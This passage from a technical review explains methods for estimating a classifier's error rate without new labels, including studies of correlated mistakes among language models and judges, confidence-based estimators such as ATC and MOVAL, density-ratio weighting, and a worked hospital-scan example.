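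With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled inputs, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points over five tasks, compared with 3.4 for the closest competitor. Fitting each classifier separately gave worse results, so comparing the classifiers helped.

The method's advantage shrinks quickly as the number of labels grows. It reduced the estimation error by a factor of 5.6 with 20 labels, 3.0 with 50 and 1.6 with 100, compared with using the labelled inputs alone. These results are therefore weak evidence that it would help a tester with 1,000 labels. The method also assumes that the labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution. Even if they do, 20 randomly chosen inputs will probably not include any of the faint tumours that all the classifiers miss.

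### How often language models make the same mistake

Language models can share errors too, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

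Models from the same company were more alike, but so were accurate models from different companies. This is a serious problem for estimates based on agreement, because the models a tester would most like to compare are the most likely to share mistakes.

Later studies found similar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not show which one.

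Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

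With the same average correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli also tried the Dawid–Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent votes.

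The reference labels in this study were majority votes of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Some of the answers counted as shared mistakes may therefore be defensible. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong on 15 questions and gave the same wrong answer on ten, about twice as many as expected by chance. But when the models agreed on an answer that differed from the official one, the official answer may have been wrong.

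Correlations between pairs of models can also understate the risk that a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and measured how often all of them were wrong on the same question. On open-ended mathematics, programming and science questions, this happened 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as expected from the correlations between pairs. On multiple-choice questions it almost never happened, probably because some of the 67 models picked the right option by luck.

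Two models whose errors are nearly independent on one task can make correlated errors on another. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks had a correlation of only 0.12, while those of a group of other models averaged 0.90. But when *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events, the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74. Forecasters' errors are usually somewhat correlated because a surprising event misleads everyone, but for people the correlation is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

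### What contradictions can prove

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second comes from shared mistakes. The tests covered 15 models with openly available weights, with each model's verdict read from its internal activity. The correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way.

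Correlation matters much more when errors are rare. If two models each accept 1% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.01% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises this rate to 0.37%, and a correlation of 0.26 raises it to 0.27%. Using models from different families would then be a useful improvement, but the overlap would still be 27 times the chance level.

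Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared mistakes without labels. They ask each model about two opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one is true, so two models that each accept both claims have accepted the same false one. For example, if two models both accept the false claim in ten of 100 pairs, and also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the tester can prove that the false agreement rate is at least 6%, although it is actually 10%.

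The other four cases are mostly what Gorbett and colleagues call flips, in which a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. If both models flip, their answers are as consistent as two correct ones. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer "yes", contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared mistakes in the models' written answers. The method works least well on models that have learned in training to avoid contradictions.

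To find the remaining shared mistakes, the researchers used labelled claims to train a detector on the models' internal activity. On new claims from the same datasets, it ranked a shared mistake above a correct agreement 82% of the time. On datasets it had not seen, this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

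## Estimating accuracy from the model's own outputs

A tester with no new labels and no second classifier still has the supplier's labelled test set and the model's outputs on the hospital's unlabelled scans. Several methods estimate the pmi from these alone. They take almost no effort to run, but each one works only if the hospital's data differ from the supplier's in a way the method allows for.

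### How the data can change

Let p(x) be the share of inputs that look like x, and p(y|x) the chance that such an input has the label y. In the other direction, p(y) is the share of inputs in class y, and p(x|y) describes what inputs of that class look like. Researchers usually distinguish these kinds of distribution shift:

| Name | What changes | What stays the same | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
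| Covariate shift | p(x) | p(y\|x) | More scans are blurred, but a scan of a given appearance is as likely to show disease as before |
| Label shift | p(y) | p(x\|y) | Disease is rarer, but diseased scans look the same as before, and so do healthy ones |
| Concept drift | p(y\|x) | Possibly p(x) | The hospital starts to count small growths as disease |

Label shift normally changes p(y|x) as well. When tumours are rarer, a doubtful spot on a scan is less likely to be one. A tester who assumes covariate shift therefore gets a different accuracy estimate from one who assumes label shift, and they may not be able to tell from the data which assumption is right.

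### One set of data, two error rates

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that even perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and labels, and of the new distribution of inputs, is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. A tester can determine it if, and only if, a further assumption leaves just one possible p(y|x) for the new inputs.

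If only one p(y|x) is possible, the tester can calculate the error rate directly. If two versions both fit the tester's data, those data can't determine the error rate of every classifier. For example, a classifier might answer "healthy" wherever the first version makes disease more likely than the second does, and "diseased" wherever the first makes it less likely. It would make more errors under the first version than under the second. No method can therefore work for every kind of shift, although the two versions might give the same error rate for a particular classifier.

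The supplier's balanced test shows how large the difference can be. The model flagged about 455 of the 1,000 scans, and 1% of those flags were wrong. Of the roughly 545 scans it left unflagged, 9.17% were diseased. At the hospital, the model flags 1.8% of scans.

If the tester assumes covariate shift and uses the flag as the only input, the error rates for flagged and unflagged scans carry over to the hospital:

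pmi = 1.8% × 1% + 98.2% × 9.17% = 9.0%

If the tester assumes label shift, the error rates for diseased and healthy scans carry over instead. The model flags 90% of diseased scans and 0.91% of healthy ones, so the share of diseased scans, d, must satisfy 0.9d + 0.0091(1 − d) = 0.018. This gives d = 1%, and

pmi = 1% × 10% + 99% × 0.91% = 1.0%

Both results fit the supplier's labels and the hospital's flags exactly. The second is correct here, but the tester needs outside information to know that. For example, an epidemiologist could probably rule out the first result, because it implies that 10.8% of the scans are diseased.

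Garg and colleagues construct a similar conflict in which the tester knows the inputs completely. The inputs in each class follow a bell-shaped curve, and the new inputs are a different mixture of the same two curves. Covariate shift and label shift both fit this mixture. They claim that the two kinds of shift give different error rates for every classifier, but their proof contains a sign error. The rates differ for most classifiers but can be equal, for instance if the classes were equally common in the old data and the classifier divides them at the midpoint.

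### Turning confidence scores into an error rate

The simplest estimate of the pmi is one minus the average confidence score on the new inputs. Neural networks are often overconfident, so testers usually calibrate the scores on old labelled data first. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen to make the scores match the accuracy on that data. Another estimate of the pmi, difference of confidences, adds the drop in average confidence to the old error rate. If the old error rate was 1% and average confidence has fallen from 98% to 95%, the estimate is 4%.

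Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), an open-source method from NannyML, also estimates precision and sensitivity. A flagged scan with a disease probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 correct flags and 0.3 false alarms. An unflagged scan with a probability of 0.02 counts as 0.02 missed cases. Adding these up gives a table of the expected numbers of correct and wrong answers. Solozobov points out that this relies on the scores staying calibrated. When the relation between inputs and labels changes, CBPE typically overestimates accuracy.

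Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which compares the scores with a threshold instead of using them as probabilities. Suppose the model made 100 errors on 10,000 old labelled scans, an error rate of 1%. The tester finds the score below which 1% of the old scans fall, say 0.70. If 3% of the new scans score below 0.70, the estimated pmi is 3%.

The model can be right about some scans below the threshold and wrong about some above it. For example, the 100 old scans below 0.70 might have included 60 errors and 40 correct answers. The total of 100 errors was then right because there were another 40 errors above the threshold. The estimate for the new scans is right only if the number of correct answers below the threshold again equals the number of errors above it. If the 3,000 new scans below 0.70 include 1,800 errors, there should be 1,200 errors above the threshold.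 If there are 2,500 errors above it instead, the true pmi is 4.3%, not the estimated 3%.

Now suppose the new scans look just like the old ones, but the hospital has started counting small growths as disease. The model misses these growths on 4% of the scans, so its pmi rises to about 5%. Its scores haven't changed, so 1% of them still fall below 0.70, and ATC would still estimate the pmi at 1%. It would give the same estimate if the pmi were 50%.

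### Weighting old errors by the new inputs

Under covariate shift, the tester can also reuse the old labels. The tester weights each old input by the density ratio, which is its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the old data. The weighted share of errors on the old data then estimates the error rate on the new data.

For example, suppose 5% of the old scans were blurred and the model misclassified 10% of those, compared with 1% of the sharp ones. Its error rate on the old scans was 1.45%. At a hospital where 20% of the scans are blurred, each old blurred scan gets a weight of 20/5 = 4 and each sharp one a weight of 80/95 = 0.84. The estimated pmi for the hospital is 20% × 10% + 80% × 1% = 2.8%.

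Testers often estimate the density ratio between new and old inputs by training a second classifier to tell them apart. If both sets are the same size, an input that is three times as likely to be new as old, according to this classifier, gets a weight of 3. *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?* (2024) shows that confidence intervals based on such weights can be valid, but only if the form chosen for the density ratio is correct.

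As with missing labels, weighting cannot make up for kinds of input that the old data lack, such as scans from a portable scanner that the supplier never tested.

Weighting also reduces precision. A sample of 1,000 old scans would contain only about 50 blurred ones, and the standard error of the 2.8% estimate would be about 0.9 percentage points. Labeling 1,000 random new scans would give a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the old labels provide the same precision as roughly 350 new ones.

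For label shift, the weights depend on the class instead of the input, so the tester first has to estimate the new class frequencies, as in the calculation that gave a disease rate of 1%. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) assumes that only the class frequencies and a few input features change, allows them to change together, and proves that under its conditions the data still determine the model's accuracy.

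### What ATC achieved in 2022

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on networks given corrupted photographs, newly collected versions of old benchmarks, and new kinds of objects within familiar classes. The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points, for one type of network after temperature scaling.

| Test | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 0.8 |
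| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 18.3 |

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) estimated accuracy clearly better than earlier methods, including one based on how often two networks disagree. But for images of living things, the error in its estimates more than doubled when the images showed kinds of living things that the network had not seen in training.

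The paper also analyses a simple problem in which a classifier uses one reliable clue and one misleading clue. ATC's estimate is correct, apart from sampling error, if the new data differ only in how common the misleading clue is. If the strongest versions of the reliable clue disappear from the new data, ATC overestimates the accuracy. A hospital that mostly sees faint tumours might have this problem.

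Some methods try to learn the relation between scores and accuracy from other labelled datasets. Garg and colleagues fitted a line to the difference of confidences on familiar kinds of object and applied it to new kinds. This reduced the estimation error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC's error was 10.2 points without any such fitting. *Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an estimator on the labelled results of many other models.

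### Calibrating each class separately

A model's average confidence can match its overall accuracy even when its scores are badly wrong for individual classes. At the hospital, the model is right about 99% of scans overall but only 50% of the scans it flags. Suppose its average confidence were 95% on flagged scans and 99.07% on the rest. Its average confidence over all scans would then be 99%, matching its accuracy, but a tester who estimated precision from the scores would get 95% instead of 50%.

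Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address this with MOVAL, a tool that calibrates the scores separately for each predicted class and averages the estimates from several methods. They tested it in 6,572 settings across six tasks. In one task, they trained a network on skin images from one collection and tested it on seven collections from other institutions. In others, networks outlined brain lesions, prostates or parts of the heart on MRI scans, including scans from machines not represented in the training data.

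The table gives the average estimation error in percentage points.

| Measure | Best existing method | MOVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, classification | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Sensitivity, classification | 19.4 | 15.8 |
| Precision, classification | 27.3 | 24.1 |
| F1, outlining on 2D images | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| F1, outlining on 3D images | 16.1 | 7.7 |

The improvements are substantial, particularly for outlining, but a hospital could learn little about missed disease from a sensitivity estimate that is typically off by 16 points. The researchers also chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure. If they used the test results to choose, a new user should expect worse results than those reported.

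Accuracy remains hard to estimate when class frequencies change. When the test set contained only the two rarest of ten classes, class-wise calibration reduced the error of the accuracy estimate from 27.0 to 21.7 points. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed the tool for changes in scanners and imaging procedures. They advise users to make sure that label definitions and the patient population stay the same, and to check the estimate on a small labelled sample if a more severe change is possible.

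### How widely the predictions spread

When given unfamiliar data, a network may confidently assign most inputs to a few classes. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies measures that use both confidence and dispersity, which is how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

The most successful measure was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of a table with one row of class probabilities per input. With two classes and the norm scaled to a maximum of 1, a model that is certain about every input scores 1 if it puts half of them in each class and 0.71 if it puts them all in one class. A model that gives every input a 50% chance of each class scores 0.5.

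Deng and colleagues compared 12 measures on many test sets, most of them artificially corrupted photographs. R², which is 1 when accuracy plotted against the measure forms a straight line, averaged 0.984 for the nuclear norm and 0.891 for ATC. On one network, it was 0.967 for the nuclear norm and 0.409 for ATC. In a separate test, they ranked 45 networks that detect tumours in microscope slides. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for ATC.

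Even when R² is high, the tester can convert a nuclear norm into an accuracy only by fitting the regression line on labelled test sets and assuming that the new data lie on it.

The nuclear norm also works poorly when some classes are rare. A perfect, fully confident model at the hospital would put 1% of the scans in one class and 99% in the other, and its nuclear norm would be only 0.77. In the experiments, the nuclear norm and similar measures became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. At the hospital, this ratio is about 0.01. Plain average confidence tracked accuracy at every level of imbalance tested.

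### Confident failures in radar

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* tested the methods on sea radar, where echoes from the waves change with the weather. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on one group of recordings, and tested each on the other 70 groups, giving 560 cases. They sorted the cases by true error rate and gave each range equal weight, so that more common cases would not outweigh the rare but severe failures.

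With two classes, target and no target, average confidence was off by 32.2 points and ATC by 27.1. Both underestimated the error rate most when it was high, because the detectors still assigned high confidence to their wrong answers.

The paper's method, probabilistic optimal transport, was off by only 3.8 points, and a version with a threshold was off by 2.2. The method assigns the labels that best fit the detector's outputs while keeping the class frequencies from training. Suppose half of the training echoes contained targets, but the detector labels 100 new echoes "no target", each with 99% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 1%. The paper's method has to label 50 of the echoes "target", contradicting the detector on each, so it gives an estimate of 50%.

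The estimated error rate of 50% is correct if half of the new echoes contain targets. If only 10% do, the true error rate is 10%, but the estimate is still 50%. The paper assumes that class frequencies stay about the same. That may be reasonable for its recordings, but the assumption would fail at a hospital that uses a model tested on balanced classes.

If the tester knows the new class frequencies, the difference between them and the predicted frequencies gives a guaranteed minimum for the error rate. At the hospital, 1.8% of the scans are flagged and 1% are diseased, so the pmi must be at least 0.8%, the same minimum that followed from the epidemiologist's number.

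### Population changes mixed with data faults

Inputs can also change because of a fault in the software that records them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. If recorded listening time falls, customers may be listening less and may soon leave, or a database error may have replaced some records with zeros, in which case customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

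The researchers simulated both causes and compared three estimates of the model's F1 score. The first reused the old score. The second used density-ratio weighting, which treats the change as a shift in the population. The third matched new records to old ones and copied the old labels, which treats the change as a fault in the data. The table gives the average error of each estimate on a scale from 0 to 1.

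| Cause | Old score | Density-ratio weighting | Copied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database error | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when the cause it assumes was present, but was worse than no correction when the other cause was present. With both causes present, keeping the old score would have been the tester's best option.

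Leest and colleagues suggest using records from the data pipeline to identify faulty fields. The tester then recreates the fault in the old labelled data and uses the unaffected fields to reweight that data for changes in the population. Across 12 public datasets with missing values, the resulting F1 estimate was off by an average of 2.6 points, compared with 4.8 for the old score and 4.0 for density-ratio weighting. These conditions were favourable, because the researchers had inserted the faults themselves and gave the method that information.

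In a 12-week simulation, labels arrived after 37 days. The combined method was more accurate on average than density-ratio weighting, but it did not detect a sharp fall in performance in week 8. The share of customers who cancelled had almost doubled from the previous week, and the recorded inputs did not show how this affected the model.

### Changed labels in fraud detection

Solozobov tested the extreme case, in which the labels change and the inputs do not. He used 590,540 real online payments made over about six months, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then monitored the inputs, the model's scores and its uncertainty over the next five 30-day periods.

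One experiment added increasing amounts of noise to three input features. Another combined several kinds of change, and a third changed the labels but left the inputs alone. The program detected the noisy inputs and the combined changes in every period. It never detected the changed labels, and no program that uses only inputs and scores could have, because neither had changed.

### Using an estimate as an alarm

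A hospital could use these methods as an alarm that signals when to pay for new labels. The alarm has to react to changes that are likely to cause errors, without raising so many false alarms that people ignore it, but it doesn't need to estimate the pmi accurately. The tester can measure the false-alarm rate without new labels by running the alarm on fresh samples of old data. How often it misses real problems depends on which changes occur, so the tester can only check this on labelled examples of past or simulated changes.

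The choice of threshold also matters. Financial firms often use the population stability index, which sums (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share) over groups of scores, and treat a value above 0.2 as a significant change. Suppose the share of low-confidence scans at the hospital doubles from 10% to 20%, and the error rates stay at 8.2% for these scans and 0.2% for the others. The pmi rises from 1% to 1.8%, but the index is only 0.08, which is too low to trigger an alarm. In other cases, a large change in the inputs does not reduce accuracy.

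When an alarm goes off, someone has to investigate and label new cases. The hospital also needs to label some cases regularly, because a lack of alarms isn't evidence that the model is still reliable. Concept drift can reduce its accuracy without changing any scores.

### Using an estimate as evidence

A claim such as "the pmi is below 2%" requires much more, because the tester must give reasons from outside the two datasets to believe that the assumed relation between inputs and labels holds at the hospital. For covariate shift, these could include evidence that both sites define disease in the same way and that images that look the same are equally likely to show disease in both populations. For label shift, the tester would have to show that tumours at the hospital are as large and as visible as those in the supplier's data.

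The confidence bound also has to include several kinds of uncertainty. If the old error rate of 1% came from ten errors in 1,000 scans, its 95% interval runs from 0.48% to 1.83%, and an ATC threshold chosen to match it is just as uncertain. Density-ratio weights add their own uncertainty. If the tester can defend the assumption for all but 2% of the scans, the estimate could also be wrong by up to two percentage points, because the model might be right or wrong about all of the remaining scans.

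The recent experiments don't provide such a bound. MOVAL's accuracy estimates were off by 3.1 points on average, and the best radar method's error-rate estimates by 2.2. Both errors are larger than the hospital model's entire pmi. The averages also cover only the changes that the researchers tested, so they would be evidence about the hospital only if its changes were similar.

A small random sample of new labels can show that an estimate is wrong. If ATC gives a pmi of 1% and 200 labelled scans contain ten errors, the estimate is almost certainly too low, since a model with that pmi would make ten or more errors in fewer than one in 10,000 such samples. Two errors would be consistent with the estimate but would not confirm it, because the exact 95% interval would run from 0.12% to 3.6%. The tester can also count each score below the threshold as a predicted error, then use the 200 labels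 to correct the estimate through prediction-powered inference. The corrected estimate is unbiased even if the old threshold no longer fits the new data.
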